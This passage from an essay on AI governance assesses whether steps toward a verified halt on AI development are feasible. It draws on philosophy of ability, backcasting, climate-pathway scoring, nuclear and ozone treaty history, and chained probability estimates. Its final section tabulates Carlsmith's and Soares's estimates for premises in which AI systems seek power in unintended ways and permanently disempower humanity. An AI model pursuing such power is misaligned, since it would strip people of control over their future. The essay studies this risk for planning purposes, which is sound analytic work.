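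Stemplowska supports the stricter view with the example of everyone in the world touching their own nose next Tuesday. This is not feasible, because billions of people have no way of finding out by Tuesday that they are supposed to do it. Yet a simple test based on the chance of success if everyone tried would rate it highly feasible, since nearly everyone would succeed.

Collins's sense of ability helps answer the claim that AI development is a force of nature. People build AI intentionally, and between them they could stop. But a step on a path needs an agent that can decide to take it, so for planning it is better to follow Lawford-Smith and treat "humanity should stop" as a hope about many separate decisions.

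The AI industry is easier to organise than humanity because it has a few leading companies, each able to make decisions. Lawford-Smith's conditions for a group to become an agent are also fairly easy to meet. Somebody has to set common goals and a procedure for assigning roles, at least two members have to let these guide their decisions, and somebody has to assign the roles. Two AI companies with a small joint office could do this. Where no capable group exists, Lawford-Smith thinks people should often work to create one, which is an example of a dynamic duty.

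"The industry should slow down" can also be shorthand for "each company should slow down". Lawford-Smith accepts this reading in two kinds of cases. In the first, success requires everyone to take part, as when a supermarket will stop giving out plastic bags only if no customer complains. In the second, each contribution does some good by itself, as with donations for malaria nets.

### Abilities in writing about AI

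Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, describes three abilities that a civilisation needs in order to develop advanced AI without losing control of it, and calls them *security factors*:

- **Safety progress** is the ability to develop more capable AI safely.
- **Risk evaluation** is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to hold development back when going further would be unsafe.

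In Carlsmith's simplified model, each developer has a *capability frontier*, the most powerful AI it has built, and a *safety range*, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The goal is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where touching patches of slime releases poison gas. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a torch, and restraint is the ability to wait until the slime has gone. A civilisation could also survive mainly through restraint, by never building superintelligence, but it would give up some of the main benefits.

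The value of these abilities depends on how hard the technical problem turns out to be, which nobody controls. Carlsmith's account of the overall chance of avoiding failure amounts to

P(success) = Σ P(problem has difficulty *d*) × P(success | difficulty *d*),

where Σ means adding up over all the levels of difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that we would succeed 95 percent of the time if it is easy and 20 percent if it is hard. The total is 57.5 percent. Perfecting our response to the easy problem would add 2.5 percentage points, whereas doubling our chances on the hard one would add 10. Carlsmith nevertheless warns against preparing only for the worst case, which may be so hard to guard against that the effort would do more good elsewhere.

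Carlsmith calls these "our" abilities, which raises Lawford-Smith's question of who "we" are. Carlsmith answers that a civilisation's security factors are whatever determines how safe, well informed and restrained each developer is, including shared research, social norms and government enforcement as well as the developer's own caution. One reckless developer can therefore cause a disaster even if all the others are careful.

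Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Slowing AI*, lists the actions available to particular agents, which it calls *affordances*. For the US government, these include imposing a moratorium, controlling exports, tracking compute, and making companies liable for misuse of their AI. For a company, they include pausing, coordinating with other companies, and publishing less research. Stein-Perlman distinguishes getting agents to use the abilities they have from giving them new ones, and suggests three ways to help companies slow down: making them want to, helping them work out which systems are risky, and helping them coordinate.

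Those three kinds of help suit companies that are unwilling to act, companies that lack some knowledge, and companies that can succeed only by acting together. This is close to sorting steps by who is able to take them, but Stein-Perlman intended it as a rough list for brainstorming. No standard scheme classifies AI policy steps this way.

### Five classes of step

The philosophers' distinctions are enough to build one.

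| Class | When a step belongs to it | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Able now and willing | The agent has the skill, the opportunity and the intention | Usually nothing, except keeping the agent willing |
| Able now but unwilling | The agent would succeed if it tried, but chooses not to | Persuasion, payment, pressure or new leaders |
| Able only together with others | Each agent can do its part, but none can produce the outcome alone | Communication, a shared procedure, and evidence that the others will act |
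| Able after building some capacity | The agent lacks a skill, tool or legal power that it knows how to get | Research, training or legislation |
| Not able by any known means | Nobody knows how to get what is missing | Basic research, or a path that avoids the step |

The first two classes differ only in willingness. The line between the second class and those below it comes from Estlund and Stemplowska, who separate being unwilling from being unable. The third class draws on Collins and Lawford-Smith, and the fourth on Gilabert's dynamic power. Honoré and Mele's distinction helps identify what an agent in the fourth class lacks. For example, an agency without trained staff needs something different from one without a right of entry.

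The last class, "not able by any known means", includes whatever logic or the laws of nature forbid. It also includes steps that nobody knows how to take, since Stemplowska argues that feasibility requires knowledge. A prisoner who doesn't know that pressing a certain stone would open a secret passage is not able to escape. The label therefore depends on what people know at the time, and a discovery could make it false.

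A step can belong to two classes at once, as when two agents can succeed only together and neither wants to.

**Refusing a chip export licence.** A government that requires licences for exporting advanced chips can refuse one today. Stein-Perlman thinks officials could often slow AI down without anyone having to persuade politicians, so a refusal may not require a political campaign. The step belongs to the first or second class, depending on the government's current policy. But preventing the buyer from getting compute usually requires help from other governments, because the buyer might rent chips abroad or turn to smugglers.

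**One company pausing alone.** A company's managers can stop a training run without any new technology, so a company that refuses is able but unwilling. Slowing down the whole field is harder to classify. If rivals carry on at full speed, one company's pause resembles pushing the car alone. If every pause reduces the danger a little, it resembles giving money for malaria nets, and each company has a reason to pause whatever the others do. ChinaTalk's argument that Chinese developers learn from American models suggests that a pause by a leading American company would slow some rivals. It would do less to slow an equally advanced American company.

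Two rival states could each stop the AI projects on their own territory, but neither can produce a joint halt alone, and at present neither wants one. Stemplowska discusses a similar case of Estlund's. Two surgeons, Slice and Patch, could save a patient if one cut and the other stitched, but cutting without stitching would make the patient's death agonising. Each is going golfing whatever the other does. Stemplowska concludes that saving the patient isn't feasible for them if they can't communicate and each has good reason to expect the other to be absent.

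Unlike Slice and Patch, Washington and Beijing can talk to each other, so their problem is easier. But talking isn't enough if each government expects the other to cheat. Stein-Perlman points out that transparency lets AI companies coordinate without having to trust one another, and the same should be true of states. So a joint halt probably requires a way to verify it.

**Verifying a halt without inspectors.** Satellites can find large data centres but can't show what the chips inside are computing. If a halt prohibited all new large data centres, governments could check much of it from space today. If it allowed data centres to operate but restricted what they computed, governments would need new tools, such as chips that produce activity reports the owner can't fake. This step belongs to the fourth class if engineers know how to develop such tools, and to the fifth if they don't. The tools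 would also have to work against a state determined to defeat them, which is much harder than working in a demonstration.

**Recalling published weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A company that has published a model's weights can delete its own copy, and governments can order websites to remove theirs and punish people who use the model. These measures might greatly reduce the model's use. But nobody knows how to find and erase every copy on private computers around the world, so a complete recall belongs to the last class.

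### Where the classification can mislead

A step's class can change quickly. A company that hasn't published its model's weights can keep them private by doing nothing, but a day after publication no one can get back every copy.

Willingness can change faster than capacity. Gilabert notes that people are more open to deep political change during a crisis, and Stein-Perlman has some hope for last-minute coordination after frightening demonstrations of what AI can do. A government might want a halt within days of a serious accident, but it couldn't train several thousand inspectors in that time. This is a good reason to start building capacities that take a long time to develop, including the capacity to halt on demand, before anyone is willing to use them.

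The boundary between "unwilling" and "unable" is harder to draw. Estlund suggests that some people are so selfish that they can't bring themselves to stop littering, and that they ought to stop anyway. Gilabert replies that such people could stop but won't, and that a person who truly couldn't decide to do something couldn't do it intentionally either. Silva thinks true inability to try is rare in politics. If even most heroin addicts can find the motivation to quit without clinical help, as Silva says, then a voter can try not to vote for a racist.

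This is fairly convincing for individuals, but a government or a company contains many people who want different things. A president may want a treaty that the Senate won't ratify, and a chief executive may want a pause but know that the board would appoint somebody else to resume training. Both organisations look unwilling from outside because the senators and directors are unwilling, but the president and the chief executive are unable to deliver the outcome alone. It is better to classify separately each group whose decision the step requires. This also helps to expose leaders who say they can't act when they have never asked for the votes.

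Misclassifying a step wastes effort. Campaigners may spend years persuading someone who already agrees but has no power to act, or researchers may develop tools for a government that doesn't want them. Carlsmith hopes that AI could help negotiate and monitor a global pause, but adds that it's unclear how much this help would achieve if governments could already impose one and lack only the political will.

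## Backcasting and pathway analysis

Backcasting identifies the steps to an end-state by starting from the desired future and working out what would have to come before it. Pathway analysis tests such steps against evidence. Energy planners developed backcasting and climate researchers have taken pathway analysis furthest, so most of the experience with both methods comes from outside AI.

### Working back from the goal

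In the early 1970s most energy forecasters assumed that demand would keep growing as before, and that countries would need many more large power stations. After the oil shocks of that decade, the physicist Amory Lovins and others instead started by describing a future of efficient machines and small renewable sources, which Lovins called a "soft energy path". *Integrated Backcasting*, by Wilson, Tansey and Leroy, reports that researchers then analysed how feasible such a future was.

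John Robinson named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982), which proposed setting policy goals first and then determining how to meet them. His *Futures under glass* (1990) recommended it for changes that take 20 to 100 years. People who expect superintelligence soon have to backcast over a much shorter period.

A forecaster estimates what is most likely to happen, usually by extending current trends. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* that this focus can distract people from asking what they want and how to get it. They add that a backcaster has fewer possibilities to consider. If three different things could happen in each of the next ten years, a forecaster would face 3^10, or 59,049, possible histories, while a backcaster would need only the ones that end in the chosen outcome.

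Forecasters also have a poor record on AI. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which the forecasts barely beat chance. But backcasting doesn't remove the need to predict, because someone still has to judge whether each step would lead to the next.

The procedure, as the futurist and novelist Karl Schroeder, in *Backcasting*, describes it, is simple:

1. Describe the end-state and set a deadline.
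2. List the ways in which it differs from the present.
3. Ask what people would have to be doing just before the end-state arrived.
4. Ask the same question about that earlier moment, and repeat until you reach the present.

Schroeder finds that group exercises usually become chaotic. People disagree about what success means, use the same word for different things, or skip steps. A typical example of skipping steps in AI policy would be to have the United States and China sign a treaty in 2028 and inspectors check every large data centre in 2029, with no step for training the inspectors.

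### A backcast from a verified halt

Suppose the verified halt is in force in 2036. A step is *necessary* if the halt can't happen without it. It is *sufficient* if it would achieve some stated result by itself, and *merely helpful* if it makes the halt more likely but isn't necessary. The dates below are illustrative.

| Working back from 2036 | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2035: The US and China bring a treaty into force | Necessary | Both countries lead this halt by definition |
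| 2035: Chipmakers supply only members of the treaty | Sufficient to hold back states with few chips for some years, but not necessary | Those states might join willingly |
| 2034: Inspectors can detect a forbidden training run | Necessary | Otherwise nobody can verify the halt |
| 2032: Negotiators agree on what to forbid and how to measure it | Necessary | Inspectors have to know what to look for |
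| 2031: Leaders in both countries prefer a joint halt to carrying on | Necessary | Neither country can force the other at an acceptable cost |
| 2030: An AI accident frightens both governments | Merely helpful | Research, voters or new leaders could also change their minds |
| 2028: Engineers from each country test inspection methods in the other's data centres | Merely helpful | Each country could test at home, though less convincingly |
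| 2027: Officials use the US-China incident channel | Merely helpful | It gives them practice in sharing information |

No single step is sufficient for the halt itself. The four necessary steps together might be enough to start a halt, but not to make it last.

The marks show where an objection would matter most. Every path to this halt includes the necessary steps, so a critic who shows that any one of them cannot be done in time has ruled out every path. The data-centre tests are only one way of preparing, so showing that they are impossible would leave other paths open.

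A step can stop being necessary if somebody redefines the goal. For example, Chinese ratification would no longer be necessary if a coalition without China could enforce a halt by controlling chips. The order of the steps is also less fixed than it looks in a table. Schroeder tried to backcast from a world of secure democracies and found that no single sequence of changes was necessary. For a halt, engineers could finish the monitoring tools before or after leaders change their minds, though finishing them first would save time.

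### Two backcasts about AI

RAND, an American policy research organisation, and the Long Run Institute held a one-day backcasting workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024. The twelve participants included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress. The organisers gave them two attractive futures set in 2045. In the first, an open-source AI tool combines the opinions of billions of people so that they can govern themselves directly, and robots do more than 95 percent of daily tasks. In the second, people with AI enhancements live in harmony with people without them. The participants split into two groups, one for each future, and each group imagined it had written a bestseller explaining how the world got there.

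The group working on the scenario with enhanced humans found a fairly concrete path. Patients would demand AI implants for chronic illnesses, regulators would approve them, and treatments would gradually become enhancements. The other group spent much of the morning doubting its scenario, including the assumption that AI would make the world economy twenty times larger. Over lunch, staff from the Long Run Institute presented three histories: workers displaced by industrial machines, the booms and busts that followed technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries.

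In the afternoon both groups talked more about institutions. They worried that a few companies would dominate AI and that governments had too little expertise to regulate them. They wanted more flexible regulation, new approaches to monopoly and more international cooperation.

Lempert and colleagues think the histories helped participants take a broader view. That may be right, but the groups were also on their second attempt by then, and no group went without the histories. The organisers did not formally evaluate the workshop, and they suggest comparing workshops with and without history in future. They deliberately left out extinction and other catastrophes, so the workshop provides little evidence about end-states such as a halt.

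In the summer of 2022, researchers in Hungary held two one-day workshops on "AI for good" with a panel of AI experts from business, universities and civil society. The experts first described an ideal future, then set goals for 2060 in four areas and proposed steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025. From these discussions, the researchers drew a map of which factors influenced which others. They published the results in 2024.

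The experts imagined an AI closely connected to people, society and nature, which the researchers called "entangled AI". Its ultimate purpose was individual well-being. For it to work, people would have to respect the planet's limits, keep control over how AI develops, make the technology open source, take part in collective decisions, and reward useful work that is now unpaid.

On the map, these preconditions have arrows leading out but none leading in, so the experts said what the preconditions would achieve but not how to bring them about. The preconditions are probably the hardest parts of the plan. The experts also didn't mention European Union regulation, although Hungary is a member and the EU was then preparing its AI Act. The study is useful for learning what this group wanted, but it doesn't show that their goals were achievable.

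### A coherent story isn't evidence

The main objection to backcasting is that a writer can connect almost any future to the present with a story in which each event makes sense given the one before. *The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) distinguishes a plausible outcome, which could happen under consistent assumptions, from a feasible one, which is "do-able under realistic assumptions". For example, it is plausible that Anna will cross a lake if she gets a boat and learns to sail, and it is feasible for her if she already has the boat and is taking lessons.

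Each event added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less probable, because it is another thing that could go wrong. Yet Jewell and Cherp cite psychological research in which people judged more detailed outcomes to be more likely. A ten-step plan for a halt may therefore persuade readers more than a three-step plan while deserving less confidence.

Backcasters can defend their method by saying that it identifies what a future would require rather than predicting it, and that a list of requirements is useful even if some prove impossible to meet. This defence is fair, but anyone who relies on it can't also cite a backcast as evidence that its end-state is reachable.

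They can also point out that backcasting was supposed to include a test of feasibility. In an encyclopedia definition quoted on the wiki Process Arts, the backcaster determines the "physical feasibility" of the future as well as the policies it needs. This test excludes many possible energy systems but hardly any form of halt, because people can physically switch off data centres.

Other backcasters have added checks. The futurist Andy Hines and colleagues worked back from 2090 to 2060 and then to 2035, forecast forwards from 2035 to 2060, and compared the results for plausibility. This can expose missing steps, but the same people are likely to make the same mistakes in both directions. Leif Thomas Olsen's *Backcasting* (2026), published on the Blog of the APA, recommends asking at every step what would make the people involved want to take it. That is a better check for AI policy, where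 unwillingness is often the obstacle. But a backcaster can invent a persuasive incentive as easily as a persuasive event, so the evidence for either has to come from outside the scenario.

### Scoring a path decade by decade

Climate researchers have faced the same objection. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, collects scenarios in which the world limits warming to 1.5°C or 2°C. Researchers generate these with computer models of energy, the economy and land use. A model can find a consistent path to the target even if voters would reject it or governments couldn't carry it out. In Falling Walls' 2026 interview *Breaking the Wall of Apolitical Climate Futures*, Jessica Jewell complained that climate policy relies on scenarios in which technologies grow as fast as we need them to.

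*On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* (Jewell and Cherp, 2020) begins by asking what is feasible, when and where, and for whom. These questions serve the same purpose as the agent, date and fixed facts in the conditional definition of feasibility. A goal such as "close most of Asia's coal plants by 2040" is specific enough to test against what governments there can do, unlike "limit warming to 1.5°C".

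Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues (2021), in *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios*, developed a scoring system for this kind of question. They chose 24 indicators covering geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional feasibility. For each indicator they set thresholds for medium and high concern, using historical data and earlier research where they could. They then scored every decade of each scenario.

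For example, a scenario raises medium concern if wind power's share of electricity grows by 10 percentage points in a decade, and high concern if it grows by 20. For nuclear power, whose plants are large and complicated, the thresholds are only 5 and 10 points. The institutional indicator compares how fast a region must cut emissions with how well its government works. IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Brutschin works, roughly describes high concern as an unprecedented and speculative rate of change, and low concern as a rate that researchers have already documented.

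Brutschin and colleagues scored the feasibility of 90 scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C and found the most concern in the institutional dimension. In many scenarios, countries with weak governments cut emissions very quickly, especially in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and the former Soviet region. Acting immediately was more disruptive at first, but waiting ten years raised greater concerns overall because countries then had to change faster.

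They present the scores as indications of where trouble is likely and let users change the thresholds online. This caution is sensible, because the scores depend on many judgements. Jewell and Cherp point out that IPCC authors rated public acceptance as a problem for electric cars but not for solar power, without studies that compared the two in the same way.

Combining the scores is also difficult. Brutschin and colleagues use the geometric mean, in which you multiply *n* scores and take the *n*th root, because they want to limit how far a good result in one dimension makes up for a bad one in another. This works when high numbers are good. But if low, medium and high concern count as 1, 2 and 3, then high numbers are bad and the geometric mean softens them. Three low concerns and one high concern give

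(1 × 1 × 1 × 3)^(1/4) ≈ 1.3,

whereas the ordinary average is 1.5. If every dimension is necessary, the worst score matters more than either average, since one blocked step is enough to stop the whole path.

Researchers could score a path to an AI halt in the same way, probably by year instead of by decade. They would need new indicators. One might compare the number of inspectors a treaty needs with the most any agency has trained in a year.

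### Comparing a step with what people have done before

Jewell and Cherp prefer to ask how often people have done something similar. They borrow a distinction from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Someone taking the *inside view* studies the plan and its obstacles, while someone taking the *outside view* looks at how similar attempts turned out. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo thought the outside view much more likely to give a realistic estimate, though people tend to dismiss it because their case seems unique.

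To combine the two views, Jewell and Cherp build a *feasibility space*. They define the step precisely, including its size and date, and look for past cases that resemble it in relevant ways. They then measure those cases on a common scale, so they can compare large countries' records with small ones', and record the conditions that affected the results. Finally, they place the proposed step among the past cases and adjust for anything special about it.

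The result is a set of zones. One study of coal, oil and gas use in power stations grouped rates of decline by whether they had many precedents, few or none, and put rates seen only in crises in a separate group. It excluded declines caused by war or economic collapse because nobody was proposing to cut emissions that way.

The final adjustment can matter a lot. An Australian plan to replace coal with wind and solar power would need coal power to fall about as fast as it did in Britain in two separate decades. But Britain's decline stalled between those decades, and its second phase coincided with falling electricity demand, which isn't expected under the Australian plan. The British case is therefore stronger evidence that the speed of each phase is feasible than that the whole plan is.

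*Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage and the requirements of climate targets* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024) applies the method to carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and stores it underground. In 2022 the world could capture about 0.04 billion tonnes a year. Companies planned to raise this to 0.34 billion by 2030, but 88 percent of the capacity planned between 1972 and 2018 was never built.

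For an optimistic estimate, Kazlou and colleagues assumed that new plans would double to about 0.6 billion tonnes and that only 45 percent would fail, as with early American nuclear power. This gives

0.04 + (0.55 × 0.6) ≈ 0.37 billion tonnes a year by 2030.

The typical 1.5°C scenario needed 0.9 billion. The researchers then tested two later periods, allowing carbon capture to grow in the 2030s as fast as solar or nuclear power had at a similar stage, and after 2040 as fast as nuclear power had at its peak. Only 10 percent of the scenarios passed all three tests, including 14 percent of those for 2°C and 4 percent of those for 1.5°C.

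This result is more informative than a statement that carbon capture "faces barriers" because it shows which part of the path is too fast and what would have to improve. The IAM Consortium's *Carbon capture and storage*, part of its criteria for evaluating climate scenarios, cites the study.

Critics of using precedent to judge feasibility argue that the future will differ from the past, since governments may adopt stronger policies and technology may get cheaper. Jewell and Cherp reply that policies and falling costs also helped past technologies, while vested interests and other obstacles slowed them down. They say anyone who expects a better outcome next time should explain why the balance between these forces will change. They don't treat a lack of precedent as proof of impossibility, and they don't object to attempts at something unprecedented if people know that it is unprecedented.

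### Three attempts to control a dangerous technology

Too few halts have occurred to calculate a failure rate like the one for carbon capture. But Jewell and Cherp think even a few well-chosen cases can inform a judgement, and three are particularly relevant to AI.

In March 1946 a committee advising the US State Department proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run all the dangerous nuclear plants. This would make inspection easier, because any such plant in national hands would itself be a violation. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations, under which no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

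Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban first and all bombs destroyed within three months. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't work without Soviet support. Either order would have left one side exposed during the transition. Perhaps no order would have worked, because Stalin was already building a bomb.

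In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. A treaty signed in Vienna in 1985 required little beyond research and cooperation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 governments agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

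The protocol made this tightening easier. Governments could vote for faster cuts in the gases it already covered, without each having to ratify a new treaty. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members with their costs. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and expected to sell the substitutes.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete nuclear test ban in 1958, but they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. In 1963 they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect without inspectors. Testing moved underground, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before.

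In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, but many seismologists thought the officials were misreading how the local rock carried the shock waves. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

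The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, but it comes into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet all three countries had stopped testing by 1996, and none resumed in the next 25 years. Most of the steps toward a binding ban succeeded and changed what governments did, even though the last step, bringing the treaty into force, is incomplete.

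### Which features carry over to AI

Some steps in a halt have good precedents. Rivals have banned activities that they could detect from a distance, as they did in 1963. Less often, they have limited a hidden activity and let each other's experts measure it, but for underground tests they agreed on how to do this only 16 years after they agreed on the limit. None of the three histories includes a successful agreement by rivals to stop developing a technology that both regard as central to their economies and armed forces; the closest attempt, the atomic plan, failed.

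An AI halt faces the same problem of who goes first as the Baruch Plan did in 1946. A halt would preserve the American lead, which gives China a reason to suspect the proposal, much as the Soviet Union suspected Baruch's. The American lead in AI is only months long and far from a monopoly, so China would be giving up less than the Soviet Union would have. But Chinese leaders may think they can catch up soon, which would make waiting more attractive.

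Today's dependence on a few chip suppliers resembles the plan to control uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium, but it took only four. Chips are much harder to make than uranium is to find, so the AI chokepoint is probably stronger, but planners should still ask how they would know if it was failing.

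The Montreal Protocol's voting rule would be especially useful for AI. Better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same compute, so governments would have to keep lowering a compute limit, unlike the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Negotiating a new treaty each time would be too slow. A treaty to halt AI development should avoid the test ban's requirement that 44 particular states ratify before it takes effect, because this gives each of them a veto. It could instead take effect once the US and China had ratified it, with trade restrictions encouraging others to join.

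Other parts of the ozone success don't carry over well to a halt on superintelligence. CFCs were a small part of the economy, and companies found substitutes. Under a halt, people could keep using existing AI models, but these wouldn't replace what investors and generals hope to get from superintelligence. CFCs also escape into the air, where anyone can measure them, while a secret training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was releasing a banned CFC, later traced much of it to eastern China, and then saw the emissions fall.

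The histories also give little reason to expect a quick halt. Even in the ozone case, 11 years passed between the Vienna treaty and the elimination of CFCs in rich countries. A halt may have to happen faster than that, while governments can still monitor AI development. The 1963 test ban treaty shows that a crisis can speed up agreement, since governments signed it less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. But diplomats and scientists had already spent five years working out what the two sides could verify.

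## Multiplying probabilities along a chain of preconditions

Backcasting produces a list of steps, and critics of an end-state can turn the list against it by multiplying. Their argument from improbability runs as follows:

1. The end-state requires steps 1 to *n*.
2. Each step is uncertain.
3. The chance that all the steps succeed is the product of their separate chances, which is small.
4. Therefore the end-state is out of reach.

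The backcast from a verified halt had eight steps. If each has a 50 percent chance, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.5^8, or about 0.4 percent, which makes a halt look very unlikely.

Policy scholars have argued about a similar calculation for decades. Pressman and Wildavsky (1984), in *Implementation*, studied a federal development programme that fell short of expectations in Oakland, California, and found it amazing that such programmes work at all. If a programme needs 70 independent approvals, each 99 percent likely, its chance of getting them all is 0.99^70, or 49 percent. If each approval is 90 percent likely, the chance is less than one in a thousand. Yet some programmes that need many approvals do succeed, so calculations like these must often be wrong.

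In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) concluded that Pressman and Wildavsky's result depended on their assumptions, that their probabilities had no empirical basis, and that their model fitted only one special case. But in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, Hupe (2011) reports that their idea is still common among policy makers, although researchers have hardly investigated it since Elinor Bowen criticised it in 1982.

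### Where the argument can fail

Premise 3 is wrong as a general rule. The correct formula for three steps is the *chain rule*:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Each probability after the first is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and steps A, B and C each succeed in 50 of them. B succeeds in 40 of the 50 futures where A does, and C succeeds in 36 of those 40, so all three succeed in 36% of futures. Multiplying the three separate 50% chances would give 12.5%. Multiplying separate chances is reliable only if the steps are independent, meaning that success in some of them doesn't change the chance of success in the rest.

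Steps towards a halt are unlikely to be independent. Two governments that have agreed on what to forbid are more likely than other governments to pay for inspectors.

Premise 1 fails if some of the steps are optional. Only four of the eight steps in the backcast were necessary, and four steps at 50 percent each give 6 percent, about 16 times the original figure. An optional step still matters, but it has to enter the calculation differently. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a frightening AI accident, and leaders would come to favour a halt 60 percent of the time after an accident and 20 percent of the time without one. The chance that they come to favour a halt is

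(0.3 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.32.

Someone who treats the accident as a requirement keeps only the first term and gets 18 percent.

Premise 2 is nearly always true, but it isn't enough. If each of twenty uncertain steps has a 99.9 percent chance of success, all twenty will still succeed together 98 percent of the time. The argument works only if the steps are well short of certain, so the critic has to defend the actual numbers. Alexander's complaint about missing evidence applies here.

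Even if the product is small, the end-state may still be feasible, because governments may be able to take steps that they probably won't attempt. But checking each step separately doesn't show that an end-state is reachable either. If ten independent steps each have an 80 percent chance of success if attempted, every one of them looks feasible, but the chance of completing all ten is only about 11 percent.

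### The "multiple-stage fallacy"

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't multiply probabilities along a chain of preconditions at all. Arbital's wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this view with a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages, gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance of passing each, and multiplied the probabilities. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures, he then had a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75 percent.

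Yudkowsky blames three errors. People use a step's ordinary probability when they should use its probability given that the earlier steps succeeded. Even those who know the rule find it hard to follow, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their view of Trump much less than watching it happen. People also forget that there may be another way to reach the goal, or that a stage may turn out to be unnecessary. For example, Trump won enough delegates that the last stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place.

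The third error is a reluctance to give very high or very low probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90 percent for a single step can't give a ten-step plan more than 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, however good the plan is. A critic can lower the number further by dividing the plan into more steps. Yudkowsky concludes that multiplying stages is "a doomed methodology".

Trump's victory alone is weak evidence for this, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. Arbital concedes that a low estimate in advance might not have been a mistake. The gap between 25 and 75 percent is better evidence, because it suggests that Silver did not adjust his figures for the last two stages to reflect what success in the first four would reveal about Trump.

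Defenders of the method reply that the chain rule is a theorem, so the formula can't be the fallacy. They say people choose the wrong inputs, either by treating optional steps as required or by failing to condition each step's probability on the earlier steps. This seems right, and Yudkowsky's own list of errors supports it. But if nearly everyone makes these mistakes, the method could still be a bad one to recommend.

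The blogger Jeff Kaufman had used the method to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman answered that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps, that no alternative route to revival was likely enough to matter, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. But he admitted to one of the errors in a first version, which had so many categories of "other" failure that they added up to 75 percent.

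Kaufman also argues that listing the steps makes people less likely to overlook what could go wrong with a plan, and that businesses use the method successfully. A company can predict what share of its website's visitors will buy something by estimating the share who complete each stage and multiplying those shares. This works better than guessing the final figure directly. But an online shop can measure each stage on large numbers of customers, and there is no comparable data on attempts at a treaty on superintelligence. Kaufman says that it would take many more examples to find out whether the method generally helps.

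### Six steps to a catastrophe

The best-known use of the method in AI safety is an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, whose later work on security factors is discussed above. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) divides one kind of AI catastrophe into six premises, each conditional on those before it. The report first appeared in 2021, and that November Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gave rough figures for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021).

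| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| It is much harder to build versions that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
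| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until almost all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **69%** |

Soares suspects that the method produced much of Carlsmith's answer. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their estimates will tend towards 50 percent and the product towards 1 in 2^*n*, which is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between them. Soares also argues that if the first one or two surprising steps on a list come true, some underlying force is probably responsible, and the later steps become much more likely than they first looked.

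Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection and included a version with three premises, which also came to about 5 percent. This is a weak check because Carlsmith deliberately kept the versions consistent with each other. Soares tried the same exercise and got 77 percent with three premises and 69 percent with six. Using six premises instead of three lowered Soares's estimate by 8 percentage points, but the two writers' six-premise estimates differ by 64 points, so most of their disagreement seems to be about AI rather than the method of multiplying probabilities.

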